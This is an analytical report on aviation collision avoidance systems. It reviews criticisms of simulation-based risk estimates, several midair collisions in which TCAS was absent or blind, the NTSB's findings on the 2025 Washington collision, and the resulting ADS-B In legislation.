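Xa's designers had also used simulated encounters to develop it. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe how they first optimised it for safety and fewer alerts, then adjusted it to meet operational requirements. A system tuned on one encounter model may perform less well in traffic that the model does not represent. EUROCONTROL's use of European radar data partly addresses this risk, although EUROCONTROL adapted its model from Lincoln Laboratory's. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended monitoring Xa in service.

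### Criticisms of the method

Two teams independently built the encounter model that Arino and colleagues used, working from the same specification, and their risk ratios differed by about 50 per cent. The two models produced compatible results on narrower questions, such as the effect of a slow response. Comparisons between two versions of the collision avoidance software, or two kinds of pilot, are therefore more reliable than any single risk ratio.

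An encounter model can also leave out rare or new situations. EUROCONTROL's model starts at 1,000 ft, so it excludes collisions close to an airport, such as the one near Washington in 2025, which investigators simulated separately. Traffic also changes over time. Controllers at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre reported that more aircraft were cruising above FL 390 than a decade earlier, that speeds varied more, and that aircraft no longer met at a few fixed points.

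Some simulations test the software on encounters that are deliberately worse than normal. Chludzinski (1999) describes about two million simulated encounters for TCAS version 7, with manoeuvres timed to make the encounters as difficult as possible for TCAS to resolve. These simulations can expose faults, but they cannot produce a risk ratio because nobody knows how often such encounters would happen. Drumm (1996) reports that variations on one encounter left less than 100 ft between the aircraft even though both simulated pilots had followed TCAS correctly. One cause was a software error that version 6.04a was meant to correct.

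Most models contain only two aircraft. In 340,000 flight hours of busy English traffic, Arino and colleagues found two encounters in which TCAS would have issued an RA with a third aircraft close enough to matter. They estimated that TCAS causes at most 1.5 near midair collisions per 10 million flight hours in such encounters. That rate would be a serious problem, at half the total they assumed without TCAS, but they based it on a single encounter and very pessimistic assumptions and thought the real rate was much lower.

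Espindle and colleagues recreated recorded encounters near Boston, including the surrounding aircraft, to test whether the "Level off" instruction in version 7.1 would cause conflicts with other traffic. It caused no additional resolution advisories, but they could reproduce only about a quarter of the encounters. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) later extended the American model to three or more aircraft.

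A more basic objection is that failures may occur together. If a model gives each crew an independent 20 per cent chance of ignoring an RA, both crews will ignore their RAs in 4 per cent of encounters. But if crews ignore RAs mainly when they can see each other's aircraft, both may do so in nearly 20 per cent of encounters. Londner and Moss warn that models which treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk where crews are least likely to respond. They built their model, in which pilot response varies with the encounter, to correct this.

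Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues argue that the usual methods only partly reflect errors in the data that TCAS receives and differences between pilots, so they developed a simulation that runs the same encounter many times while varying both. Such simulations often produce more near midair collisions than the usual method. The increase is larger for Xa than for TCAS, so Xa's advantage may be somewhat smaller than the standard comparison suggests. Pilots' failure to respond still affects collision risk much more than the choice between the two systems.

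Finally, two aircraft can have a near midair collision without touching, for example by passing 400 ft apart horizontally and 80 ft apart vertically. Arino and colleagues reply that using near midair collisions tends to slightly understate TCAS's effectiveness, which is the safer direction for an error. This answers the objection for risk ratios, but not for predictions of the number of collisions, which also depend on the assumption that one in ten near midair collisions is an actual collision.

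## Collisions in which the system was missing, switched off or blind

TCAS can prevent a collision only if at least one of the two aircraft carries it and the other transmits a correct altitude. In five collisions between 1996 and 2019, the crews lacked this protection, either because neither aircraft had TCAS or because one aircraft's altitude was missing or probably wrong. None of these crews received an advisory, so none had to choose between TCAS and a controller.

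### Aircraft without TCAS: Charkhi Dadri

On 12 November 1996, a Saudi Boeing 747 climbing out of Delhi collided near Charkhi Dadri with a Kazakh Ilyushin Il-76 descending towards the airport. All 349 people on both aircraft died. The official Indian inquiry, *Report of Court of Inquiry on Mid-Air Collision* (Lahoti, 1997), found that neither aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

The controller had told the 747 to maintain FL 140 and the Il-76 to maintain FL 150, which would have left 1,000 ft between them as they passed head-on. Delhi had only primary radar, which shows an aircraft's position but not its altitude, so he had to rely on the crews to report their altitudes. Seventy-seven seconds before the collision, the Il-76's radio operator reported reaching FL 150, but the aircraft was at about 16,400 ft and still descending.

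The controller then told the Il-76 that the 747 ahead was at "level 140". He did not have to do this, because the aircraft had standard separation, but crews from former Soviet countries had often misunderstood instructions in English. Lahoti concluded that everyone in the cockpit except the radio operator took "level 140" as permission to descend. About 18 seconds before the collision, the captain asked what level they had been given. Four seconds before it, the radio operator shouted that they should get back to 150. Both aircraft were probably in cloud, so neither crew could see the other in time.

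At TCAS's normal thresholds, the Il-76 would have received an RA about 30 seconds before the collision. The 747, which was flying level, would have received one a few seconds later. TCAS on the 747 alone would probably have prevented the collision, since with 25 seconds' warning a standard descent takes an aircraft down about 460 ft. But it would have needed altitude reports from the Il-76's transponder. Nobody in Delhi could have noticed if these were missing, because the airport had no secondary radar to receive them.

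The Il-76 did not have an altitude alert, a simpler device that warns the crew when the aircraft is leaving the level they have selected. Lahoti thought one would have greatly improved the chances of avoiding the collision, provided the crew understood the clearance and selected the right level. That condition is a serious limitation here, because most of the crew apparently believed their level was FL 140. TCAS would have worked whatever level they believed was theirs.

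Lahoti rejected the argument that secondary radar would have prevented the accident, noting that two airliners had collided over Zagreb in 1976 even though controllers there had it. Secondary radar is no guarantee against collision, but it would have shown the controller that the report of reaching FL 150 was wrong. At the Il-76's average rate of descent, he would have had about half a minute to act after the aircraft descended through its assigned level.

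India made collision avoidance systems compulsory from January 1999, and ICAO's worldwide requirement followed in 2003. India had made the route one-way in August 1997. In December 1998 the government told the upper house of parliament that it was replacing the old radars with new ones that included secondary radar (Rajya Sabha, 1998).

### Military transports off Namibia

A US Air Force C-141 and a German Air Force Tupolev Tu-154 collided about 65 nautical miles off the Namibian coast on 13 September 1997. All 33 people on board the two aircraft died, according to the Aviation Safety Network. Neither aircraft had TCAS, and the requirements for airlines to carry it did not cover military aircraft, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia.

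The controllers in Windhoek could not have separated the aircraft, because they did not know the Tu-154 was there. FlightGlobal reported that they had not received its flight plan and that its crew had not yet called them. In their last message to Windhoek, the C-141's crew said they were level at 35,000 ft. Learmount reported that the Tu-154's crew had given the same altitude in their last known report, to controllers in Accra.

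The US Air Force's investigation found that the Tu-154's incorrect cruising altitude was the primary cause, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Cites Faulty Altitude*. Colonel William Schell, who led the investigation, also blamed the slow and convoluted network that carried flight plans between control centres. In an opinion reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, he wrote that the absence of TCAS was not a cause but that a working TCAS could have prevented the accident.

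Both halves of that opinion are reasonable. The lack of TCAS did not put the two aircraft at the same altitude, but once they were there, only the pilots' eyesight could prevent a collision. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, had warned in 1996 that only luck and Africa's relatively empty skies had so far prevented one. The US Air Force finally paid for TCAS after this accident, according to Code7700's *Case Study C-141 65-9405 & Luftwaffe 74*, a page on a pilot's personal website.

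### A transponder on standby over Brazil

On 29 September 2006, a Gol Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet, both almost new and equipped with TCAS, collided head-on at FL 370 over the Amazon. The Legacy's left winglet struck the 737's left wing, and the 737 broke up, killing all 154 people on board. The damaged Legacy made an emergency landing.

FlightGlobal's *Amazon collision inquiry attempts to explain Legacy's deactivated TCAS* reports that the Legacy's TCAS had been inactive for nearly an hour because its transponder had stopped transmitting. A single setting in one cockpit had therefore disabled the Legacy's TCAS and left the 737's TCAS unable to detect the Legacy. The 737's crew had no way of knowing, because an aircraft that does not reply does not appear on a TCAS display.

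Brazil's accident investigation agency, CENIPA (2008), could not determine with certainty why the transponder had stopped. It considered five scenarios and thought it most likely that the captain had accidentally switched the transponder to standby while looking up fuel data on a radio management unit, which also controls the transponder. AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008) adds that each pilot had only five hours at the controls of a Legacy 600. They had learned during the flight that part of the runway at Manaus was closed, and were busy working out how much fuel they could carry on the next flight. The transponder began transmitting again three minutes after the collision.

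The NTSB agreed that the crew had probably switched the transponder off by accident, but gave much more weight to air traffic control. It argued in its *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident* that both crews were following clearances that sent them in opposite directions along the same airway at the same level. FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB as saying that the accident resulted from "numerous individual and institutional ATC factors". According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB also objected that CENIPA had acknowledged the air traffic control failings but had not analysed them sufficiently or included them in its conclusions about the cause.

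The NTSB's emphasis seems right for explaining how the aircraft came to be at the same level, since the transponder had no part in that. Neither crew had a warning because the transponder had failed. Its failure also removed the Legacy's altitude reports from the controllers' radar, so they too had a chance to notice that something was wrong. By then, radio contact was poor. According to Code7700's *Case Study EMB-135BJ N600XL & GOL 1907*, the Legacy's crew heard one call but missed some of the digits. They asked the controller to repeat it, got no answer, and tried seven more times.

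### A false altitude over Senegal

On 5 September 2015, a Ceiba Boeing 737 carrying 112 people was flying east from Dakar at FL 350. A Senegalair HS-125, an ambulance jet with seven on board, was coming the other way on the same route. Its crew had confirmed to the Dakar controllers that they were at FL 340. The HS-125 hit the top of the 737's right winglet. The 737 flew on for almost three and a half hours and landed safely. The HS-125's crew answered no more calls, and the jet passed over Dakar at FL 350 and crashed into the sea nearly an hour after the collision. Searchers never found the aircraft or its recorders.

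BEA Sénégal's *Accident survenu le 05 septembre 2015 dans la FIR terrestre de Dakar* (2017), the official investigation report, describes tests of the 737's TCAS at its manufacturer in Atlanta. The unit worked normally, and its memory held an RA against another aircraft but none against the HS-125. The HS-125's own TCAS had failed intermittently in 2013 and 2014, and nobody had replaced its computer.

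The HS-125 had shown signs of altitude problems for two months:

- On 10 July its two main altimeters differed by 200 ft.
- On 23 July its crew reported FL 320, but an oncoming Arik Air 737 at FL 310 saw it on TCAS at its own level.
- On 31 August radar showed it at FL 350 when it should have been at FL 360.
- On the outbound flight on the day of the collision, radar showed it at FL 311 and then at FL 333, when its clearance was for FL 330.

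In July the Arik crew had told the HS-125's pilots by radio that something was wrong with their instruments. The pilots did not record a fault in the technical log, and the aircraft kept flying in airspace where opposing traffic passes only 1,000 ft away.

BEA Sénégal considered two explanations for the earlier discrepancies. In the first, an altimeter was wrong and the transponder was right. The crew would have flown at the wrong level without knowing it, but TCAS would have received their true altitude and issued an RA. In the second, the altimeters were right and the transponder reported 1,000 ft too low. A crew whose reported altitude looked wrong to a controller might then have climbed 1,000 ft to correct it.

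If the HS-125 had a transponder error of this kind, it would have been at FL 350 at the time of the collision while transmitting FL 340. The 737's TCAS would have calculated a vertical gap of 1,000 ft, the normal spacing between level aircraft, so it would not have alerted the crew.

The lack of an RA therefore suggests a transponder fault, but a later radar record is hard to reconcile with that. When the HS-125 came into radar range about nine minutes after the collision, its transponder was reporting FL 350. If it had also reported FL 350 just before the collision, the 737 should have received an RA. The fault may have been intermittent, as the readings on the outbound flight suggest, or the aircraft may have changed altitude after the impact. *H25B / B738, en-route, south eastern Senegal, 2015*, an online summary of the accident, states that altimetry problems prevented TCAS from activating.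 That is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. According to AeroInside's *Ceiba Intercontinental B738 over Senegal on Sep 5th 2015* (2017), the official conclusion was that the HS-125 had not kept to its assigned level and that faulty air data may have contributed.

Controllers could not have caught the error at the time because the collision happened outside radar coverage. BEA Sénégal made recommendations on what to do when an aircraft's vertical position is in doubt, delays in reporting technical incidents, and keeping a lookout. It also repeated French recommendations made after a 2010 incident between an Air France A318 and a small Pilatus PC-12.

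### Sightseeing aircraft over Alaska

Two floatplanes carrying sightseers collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, on 13 May 2019. The collision killed all five people on the smaller plane, a de Havilland Beaver, and one of the eleven on the other, a de Havilland Otter. Both planes were heading towards the same lakes, the Beaver in level flight and the Otter descending. No controller was separating them, so the pilots had to see and avoid each other. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over George Inlet* (2021) is the official report.

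Neither aircraft had to carry TCAS, but both had ADS-B equipment and a traffic display. The Otter's display could not give visual or spoken alerts. The Beaver's pilot used a tablet app that could, but according to the NTSB's *Limitations of See-and-Avoid, Lack of Warning Alerts, Led to Alaska Midair Collision*, it would not have given one because the Otter was not broadcasting its altitude. The Aviation Safety Network reports that a control unit on the Otter was switched off, which disabled the warning in the Beaver, much as a switch in one aircraft had disabled the warning in the other before the collision over Brazil.

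The pilots therefore had to spot each other by eye, and a pilot generally needs at least 12.5 seconds to avoid another aircraft after spotting it, according to Anchorage Daily News' *NTSB finds probable cause in deadly 2019 midair collision near Ketchikan* (2021). The NTSB attributed the accident to the limits of see-and-avoid and the lack of alerts. It called for spoken traffic alerts on aircraft that carry passengers commercially, and told the FAA in a letter that the lack of an ADS-B In requirement for charter and air tour flights was a safety issue. NBAA (2021), the American business aviation association, welcomed the board's advice that pilots should learn what their traffic equipment can do and add a device with alerts if necessary.

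### Wider mandates, failure warnings and other sensors

A perfectly maintained TCAS may still give no protection from a particular aircraft. The 737 crews over Brazil and Senegal both had equipment that was apparently working, and their displays could not have shown them that it would fail to detect the aircraft ahead or would get its altitude wrong.

Requiring more aircraft to carry TCAS would probably have prevented the collisions at Charkhi Dadri and off Namibia. It would have made no difference over Brazil or Senegal, where all four aircraft already had it. TCAS II is expensive for small aircraft, and many of them cannot climb at the 1,500 ft per minute that it assumes. A display with ADS-B In and spoken alerts is a more realistic requirement, although it still depends on what the other aircraft transmits. The Washington collision of 2025 revived the argument for requiring one. According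 to the NTSB, midair collisions accounted for only about 7 per cent of fatal accidents among American air tour operators between 1982 and 2020, so spending on a mandate could leave less money for preventing the other 93 per cent.

A failure warning would better address what happened over Brazil. In 2007 American investigators recommended that any loss of the collision avoidance system in flight should trigger an aural and visual warning that the pilots must acknowledge. Such a warning would have given the Legacy's crew nearly an hour to respond. But it reaches only the crew whose equipment has failed, and only if the equipment can detect the failure. A transponder that transmits the wrong altitude may appear to be working normally. The HS-125's pilots had already heard from another crew that their altitude was wrong, and they kept flying, so another warning might not have stopped them.

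A radar or camera on the aircraft could detect other aircraft without relying on their transponders, but it would have to work at long range. TCAS issues an RA to two fast jets meeting head-on when they are about nine nautical miles apart. At that distance, an error of one degree in the vertical angle puts the other aircraft nearly 1,000 ft too high or too low, so an avoidance system using the sensor could easily choose the wrong direction. A camera also could not see through cloud like that near Charkhi Dadri. Such sensors are more promising for slower aircraft, which are much closer together when they need to start avoiding each other.

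An aircraft with ADS-B In could check for a false altitude report more cheaply by comparing the other aircraft's satellite-derived altitude with its own. If the satellite-derived altitudes matched but the pressure altitudes were 1,000 ft apart, one of the pressure altitudes would have to be wrong. This check might have exposed a transponder error over Senegal if the HS-125 had been broadcasting its satellite-derived altitude. It would not have helped over Brazil, because airliners and business jets normally broadcast ADS-B through the same transponder that answers TCAS, and the Legacy's was on standby.

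## What the investigation of the 2025 Washington collision found

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Unlike the 737 over Brazil, the jet could detect the other aircraft, and its TCAS gave the pilots a traffic advisory (TA) about 20 seconds before impact. It gave no resolution advisory (RA) because TCAS does not issue them close to the ground.

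The jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was operating for American Airlines and arriving from Wichita with 64 people aboard. The helicopter, call sign PAT25, had a crew of three. Its pilot was flying her annual evaluation with night vision goggles, and an instructor beside her handled the radio. The NTSB reconstructed the accident from both aircraft's recorders, radar data, tower recordings and interviews.

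### A helicopter route under the approach

Helicopter Route 4 ran along the east bank of the Potomac, opposite the airport, with a maximum altitude of 200 ft. Aircraft landing on runway 33 descended across the same stretch of river. The normal separation there between a jet and a helicopter flying under visual rules was 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 ft vertically, but following the route guaranteed neither. The route had no side boundaries, and FAA staff testified that helicopter routes were not designed to separate helicopters from other traffic.

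Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly assumed that staying below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners. One had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. The tower had told him to hold each time he neared the runway's approach path, so he had never seen how small the gap was. Airline pilots' charts did not show the helicopter routes, and only one of four PSA pilots interviewed knew their locations and altitudes.

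Controllers used runway 33 to reduce traffic on runway 1, where departures had to fit between arrivals. That evening the tower had asked for four miles between arriving aircraft, but nine of the last 16 arrivals were closer than that. The controller asked the crew ahead of flight 5342 to switch to runway 33, and when they declined, he asked flight 5342. The captain told his first officer, "I really don't want to," but then decided that they could.

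### The last two minutes

| Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter about a CRJ (the jet's type) circling to runway 33. The instructor says he has it in sight, and the controller approves visual separation |
| 30 | The jet is turning onto its final approach at about 500 ft |
| 26 | A conflict alert starts in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks whether the helicopter has the CRJ in sight. The jet's crew receives a TA |
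| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ, but a transmission from the helicopter blocks most of the message |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| 6 | The instructor tells the pilot to move left |
| 1 | The jet's crew pulls the nose up |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 ft |

Under visual separation, the helicopter's crew were responsible for watching the jet and keeping clear of it. When the instructor first reported the jet in sight, it was 6.5 nautical miles away, and its lights were one of five sets approaching from the south. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. An Army instructor who was not on the flight admitted he had sometimes asked for visual separation before he could see the traffic, because otherwise he might have to hold. A former manager said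 the tower relied on pilots to keep visual separation "99% of the time".

Poor radio reception made the mistake harder to discover. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's recording of the first message, and the NTSB believed this left the crew expecting the jet to stay out of their way. The recording does include "for runway three three", which gave the crew a weaker clue to the jet's path.

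One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that" in the controller's instruction. Those words would have been a much clearer warning that the jet was about to cross in front of them. The instructor seems to have thought instead that the controller was concerned that they had drifted towards the middle of the river. He told the pilot to come left and added, "I think that's why he's asking."

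The jet's crew could hear the controller but not the helicopter's crew, who were on a different frequency. They heard him ask PAT25 about a CRJ, but he never told them there was a helicopter nearby.

### Why the helicopter was too high

The helicopter was nearly 80 ft above the route's limit when it collided. About four minutes earlier, the pilot said they were at 300 ft and the instructor replied that he had them at 400 ft. The NTSB found that the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how far a barometric altimeter, which calculates height from air pressure, could be wrong and still pass inspection.

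Army maintenance rules allowed an altimeter error of 50 ft in a ground test at sea level, and 70 ft in a check before a test flight. The wing-like supports that carried the helicopter's external fuel tanks could add to the error. Army standards also allowed pilots to stray 100 ft from their intended altitude. These tolerances are large on a route with a ceiling of 200 ft, though they matter little at 5,000 ft.

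The instructor's altimeter also sent altitude in 100 ft steps to the transponder. If the altimeter read too low, nearby TCAS units would also have received too low an altitude.

Flying the helicopter at the right altitude might have prevented the collision, but the crossing would still have been unsafe. At exactly 200 ft, the helicopter would have passed only about 80 ft below the jet at the collision point, within the 100 ft vertical limit for a near midair collision.

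### One controller for airliners and helicopters

Under the tower's procedures, a separate controller should normally handle helicopters until 21:30 on weekdays, but the supervisor could combine the two jobs. They had been combined since 15:40, although the controller doing them had changed. The supervisor said that he had enough staff to split the jobs but did not think the traffic required it.

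About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, including five helicopters. In the last three minutes he made 7.7 transmissions a minute, up from about 4.5 earlier. He spent 60 per cent of the last two minutes speaking or listening on the radio. He had meant to tell flight 5342 about the helicopter, but thought the jet would land before the helicopter reached its path.

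The conflict alert sounded only about six seconds before the jet's TA. The controller then asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet, which was reasonable if they had identified it correctly. But he did not issue a safety alert, the urgent warning that controllers must give when aircraft are dangerously close. The NTSB thought that such a warning to both crews could have prevented the collision.

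The supervisor could not remember hearing the conflict alert. The NTSB recommended changing the alerts to better reflect how serious a conflict is. The change matters most at an airport like Reagan National, where aircraft routinely passed close together under visual separation.

### What the jet's TCAS did

The jet had version 7.0 of TCAS II, which stops giving RAs when the aircraft descends below 900 ft above the ground. It still gives a TA below that height when another aircraft is about 20 seconds from the closest point of approach or within 0.3 nautical miles.

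The jet was at 448 ft when its TCAS issued a TA. The helicopter was about one nautical mile away and the two were closing at about 200 knots, which gives a tau of 18 seconds. TCAS therefore worked as designed. In a descent, TCAS stops announcing TAs aloud below 400 ft. The jet was descending at about 8 ft per second, so if the TA had come six seconds later, the pilots would have had only the visual warning.

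The "Traffic, traffic" alert does not tell pilots where to look, so they have to find the other aircraft on the display and then search for it outside. The captain was flying a turn by hand at night, close to the ground, and his display covered a radius of 10 nautical miles, so the helicopter's symbol would have been only a tenth of the way from the centre to the edge. The flight recorder did not show whether TCAS had given a bearing. Neither pilot mentioned the TA, and they apparently did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

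TCAS gave no instruction near Washington that could conflict with a controller's, unlike in the Überlingen collision, where one crew followed a controller while the other followed an RA.

### Where the altitude limit came from

The limit dates from the early development of TCAS. Aircraft waiting to take off were triggering RAs in aircraft coming in to land, so the designers withheld RAs at low altitude. Mode S transponders can now report that an aircraft is on the ground, which would allow a lower limit without bringing back those alerts. According to the NTSB, however, the limits were never adjusted.

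The shortest warning TCAS is designed to give is 15 seconds. If the jet's crew had received a climb RA 15 seconds before the collision, responded after five seconds and climbed at 1,500 ft per minute, a rough calculation suggests that the jet would have been about 260 ft above its actual path when it reached the helicopter. If they had taken ten seconds to respond, it would have been only about 100 ft above that path.

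### What the helicopter carried

The helicopter had no TCAS and no built-in traffic display. Its pilots had tablets with a navigation app, and at least one tablet was connected to a portable ADS-B receiver. The app could have given a visual and spoken alert about the jet 48 seconds before the collision, more than twice as much warning as the jet's crew received.

The alert would have been little help because Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets while flying low along the river, their helmets could not receive the tablet's audio, and the cabin was too noisy to hear it otherwise.

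The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out. Army procedures barred crews from broadcasting on sensitive missions, which included this training flight because it used mission sites. The transponder could not have broadcast anyway, because its settings had been wrong since it was installed. The FAA found no ADS-B transmissions from this helicopter in the previous two years.

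The NTSB found that the helicopter's missing ADS-B Out broadcast, which received a lot of attention after the accident, made no difference to the warnings that night. The jet had no ADS-B In to receive the broadcast, and its TCAS was already getting replies from the helicopter's transponder. The broadcast would not have given the controller better information either.

ADS-B In on the jet could have helped even without a broadcast from the helicopter. Ground stations can send ADS-B In users the positions of aircraft that radar has detected, and radar was tracking the helicopter. But no certified ADS-B In equipment was available for the CRJ700 at the time.

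### What newer systems might have done

The NTSB simulated the circumstances of the accident with equipment the aircraft did not have, including two versions of ACAS X.

| Equipment | Result for this encounter |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, as in the accident | TA about 20 seconds before the collision, no RA |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | TA about 8 seconds earlier |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with RAs allowed at lower altitude | RA for the jet's crew, and more than 90% less risk of collision |
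| ACAS Xr on the helicopter | Significantly less risk of collision |

The eight extra seconds would have helped but might not have been enough. A pilot needs 12.5 seconds to avoid an aircraft after spotting it, so the jet's crew had to spot the helicopter within about seven seconds of their traffic advisory. With ACAS Xa they would have had about 15 seconds, but they would still have been searching at night against the lights of the city.

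The NTSB also wants Xa to announce where the other aircraft is and to show which way it is moving. Xa could do this with ADS-B data, but the current standard does not require it. With a spoken position, pilots would not have to look at the display before searching outside.

The 90 per cent reduction applies only to this one encounter, so it does not mean that a lower limit would prevent nine in ten collisions near airports. It also depends on the crew obeying the RA, which would have meant climbing away from a landing. Londner and Moss found that crews on parallel approaches seldom do this. The simulated benefit is therefore probably an upper estimate, although crews might respond better to a rarer and more obviously serious alert.

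Neither of the two ACAS X systems was ready to install. Boeing and Airbus would not fit Xa until European regulators accepted it, which they did in March 2025. No Xa equipment was available for the CRJ fleet when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. The standards for Xr were still in draft, with an alerting cutoff of 100 or 200 ft under consideration. Either cutoff would have allowed Xr to alert at the helicopter's altitude.

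The main objection to a lower limit is that it would bring more needless RAs. Helicopters often pass close to landing aircraft on purpose, and TCAS cannot detect that a pilot has agreed to keep clear. An RA during the last few hundred feet of an approach would usually lead to a go-around, which adds work for the crew and a busy tower.

A simulation of one collision can estimate the benefit of a lower limit, but researchers would need to simulate many ordinary approaches to estimate this drawback. The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X and to require them only if they prove safe. Evaluating them first seems right, since crews who receive many needless RAs may stop trusting the necessary ones.

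### Warnings before the collision

Controllers at the airport had tried for years to change Route 4. After a near midair collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of them proposed moving the route east, away from the approach to runway 33. Investigators found no written record of the proposal or of any reply. One member of the group remembered hearing that the route had to stay where it was for reasons of security or continuity of government.

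In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. It had identified them with the help of an FAA tool that searches radar and other tracking data for risky encounters. The aircraft later collided at one of them. The FAA left the hotspots off the chart because it used that term only for places on the ground where aircraft might collide.

By the second day of an inspection of the tower in June 2022, a team had found 33 failures to follow requirements, and it suspended the inspection to help the tower correct them. A year later, inspectors saw many helicopters flying close to arriving aircraft without the controller telling either crew about the other.

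In May 2023 the approach controllers asked to cut arrivals on runway 1 in good weather from 36 an hour to 32. The tower's operations manager said district management called the request "too political".

Pilots' reports gave a much weaker sign of the danger. NASA's voluntary reporting system held 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport from 1988 to 2024, fewer than one a year. The NTSB found that the danger was apparent in several sources of data, but that the FAA, the Army and the airlines did not share and analyse them effectively. The FAA also could not produce records of the annual reviews of the helicopter chart that its rules required.

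Controllers had warned about this exact crossing and proposed a specific change more than a decade before the accident. It is therefore hard to argue that the danger was clear only in hindsight, even though warnings are easy to find after an accident and other airports may have had similar ones.

### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed the FAA's failures first. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system had also relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving.

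The other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep visual separation, the tower team's high workload and loss of awareness of the traffic, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter error. The limits of the warning systems on both aircraft were a contributing factor. This ranking seems fair, because a safer route would have kept the aircraft apart without a last-minute warning.

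The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in its final report, 33 of them to the FAA. On collision avoidance, it asked the FAA to:

- require ADS-B In, with a traffic display and audible alerts, wherever aircraft must already have ADS-B Out
- require ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing ones that must now carry TCAS
- require Xr on all helicopters in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports, once it is available

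It also asked the FAA to find a way to alert controllers and pilots when two radio transmissions block each other. It wanted military aircraft to have ADS-B In with alerts that the crew can hear.

### Changes at the airport

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. In February 2025 it cut good-weather arrivals on runway 1 from 36 to 30 an hour. On 14 March, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from the helicopter charts. It also banned the use of runway 33 and the airport's other short runway during certain helicopter operations nearby. The NTSB judged that these steps went further than it had asked.

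These measures deal directly with the main cause and did not have to wait for new equipment. However, the number of fully qualified controllers available to work at the tower fell from 25 at the time of the accident to 20 in January 2026, although the authorised number rose from 28 to 30.

### The ADS-B In legislation

The Senate and the House of Representatives wrote competing bills. The Senate's bill, the *ROTOR Act*, was meant to require ADS-B In on all aircraft. Clarke, in *New ADS-B Mandate Set to Advance Though Senate Committee*, reported that it gave the FAA two years to issue a final rule and set a December 2031 deadline for installing the equipment. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025.

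In February 2026 the House voted on the Senate's bill under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. The Lobby News' *ROTOR Act*, a page that tracks the bill, gives the result as 264 to 133, one vote short. The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April. That bill was more comprehensive and was meant to address all 50 recommendations, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

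On 17 November, negotiators announced an agreement on civilian aircraft, but Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that they had not yet settled the rules for the military. They announced a full compromise on 7 December. The next day, *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (IANS, 2026) reported that Congress had not passed it and that the legislative text was still to come. Committee leaders expected a vote on it as part of a larger year-end package.

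The compromise would set these deadlines:

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| FAA proposes a rule on ADS-B In | One year after the bill becomes law |
| FAA revises its rules on military flights without ADS-B Out | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Aircraft that must have ADS-B Out also carry and use ADS-B In | 31 December 2031 |
| Extension for some existing aircraft that need a built-in system | Up to two more years |

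The requirement would cover commercial, private and military aircraft, with exceptions for some special and experimental ones. Larger passenger aircraft would need a built-in cockpit system instead of a portable receiver.

The ROTOR Act would stop the military from using its exemption for "sensitive government missions" on routine or proficiency flights or on flights carrying other federal officials, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). An evaluation flight like PAT25's would presumably lose the exemption. The bill also calls for annual reviews of exemptions and audits of how well the FAA oversees them. These checks matter because the helicopter's transponder had been set up incorrectly, and a rule requiring it to broadcast would not have fixed that by itself.

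NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had had ADS-B In, ABC News reported. That is plausible, because an early alert with the jet's position could have shown the helicopter's crew that they were watching the wrong lights, but the evidence does not make it certain. The helicopter already had a portable form of ADS-B In, which did not help because nobody was watching it or could have heard it. ADS-B In also does not tell pilots how to avoid a collision, so both crews would still have had to find the other aircraft and choose a manoeuvre.

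The compromise does less about RAs. It directs the FAA to develop a plan for advancing ACAS X, whereas the NTSB wanted the FAA to require the system (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Unless the FAA goes further, an airliner could meet the 2031 deadline and still receive no RA at 448 ft.
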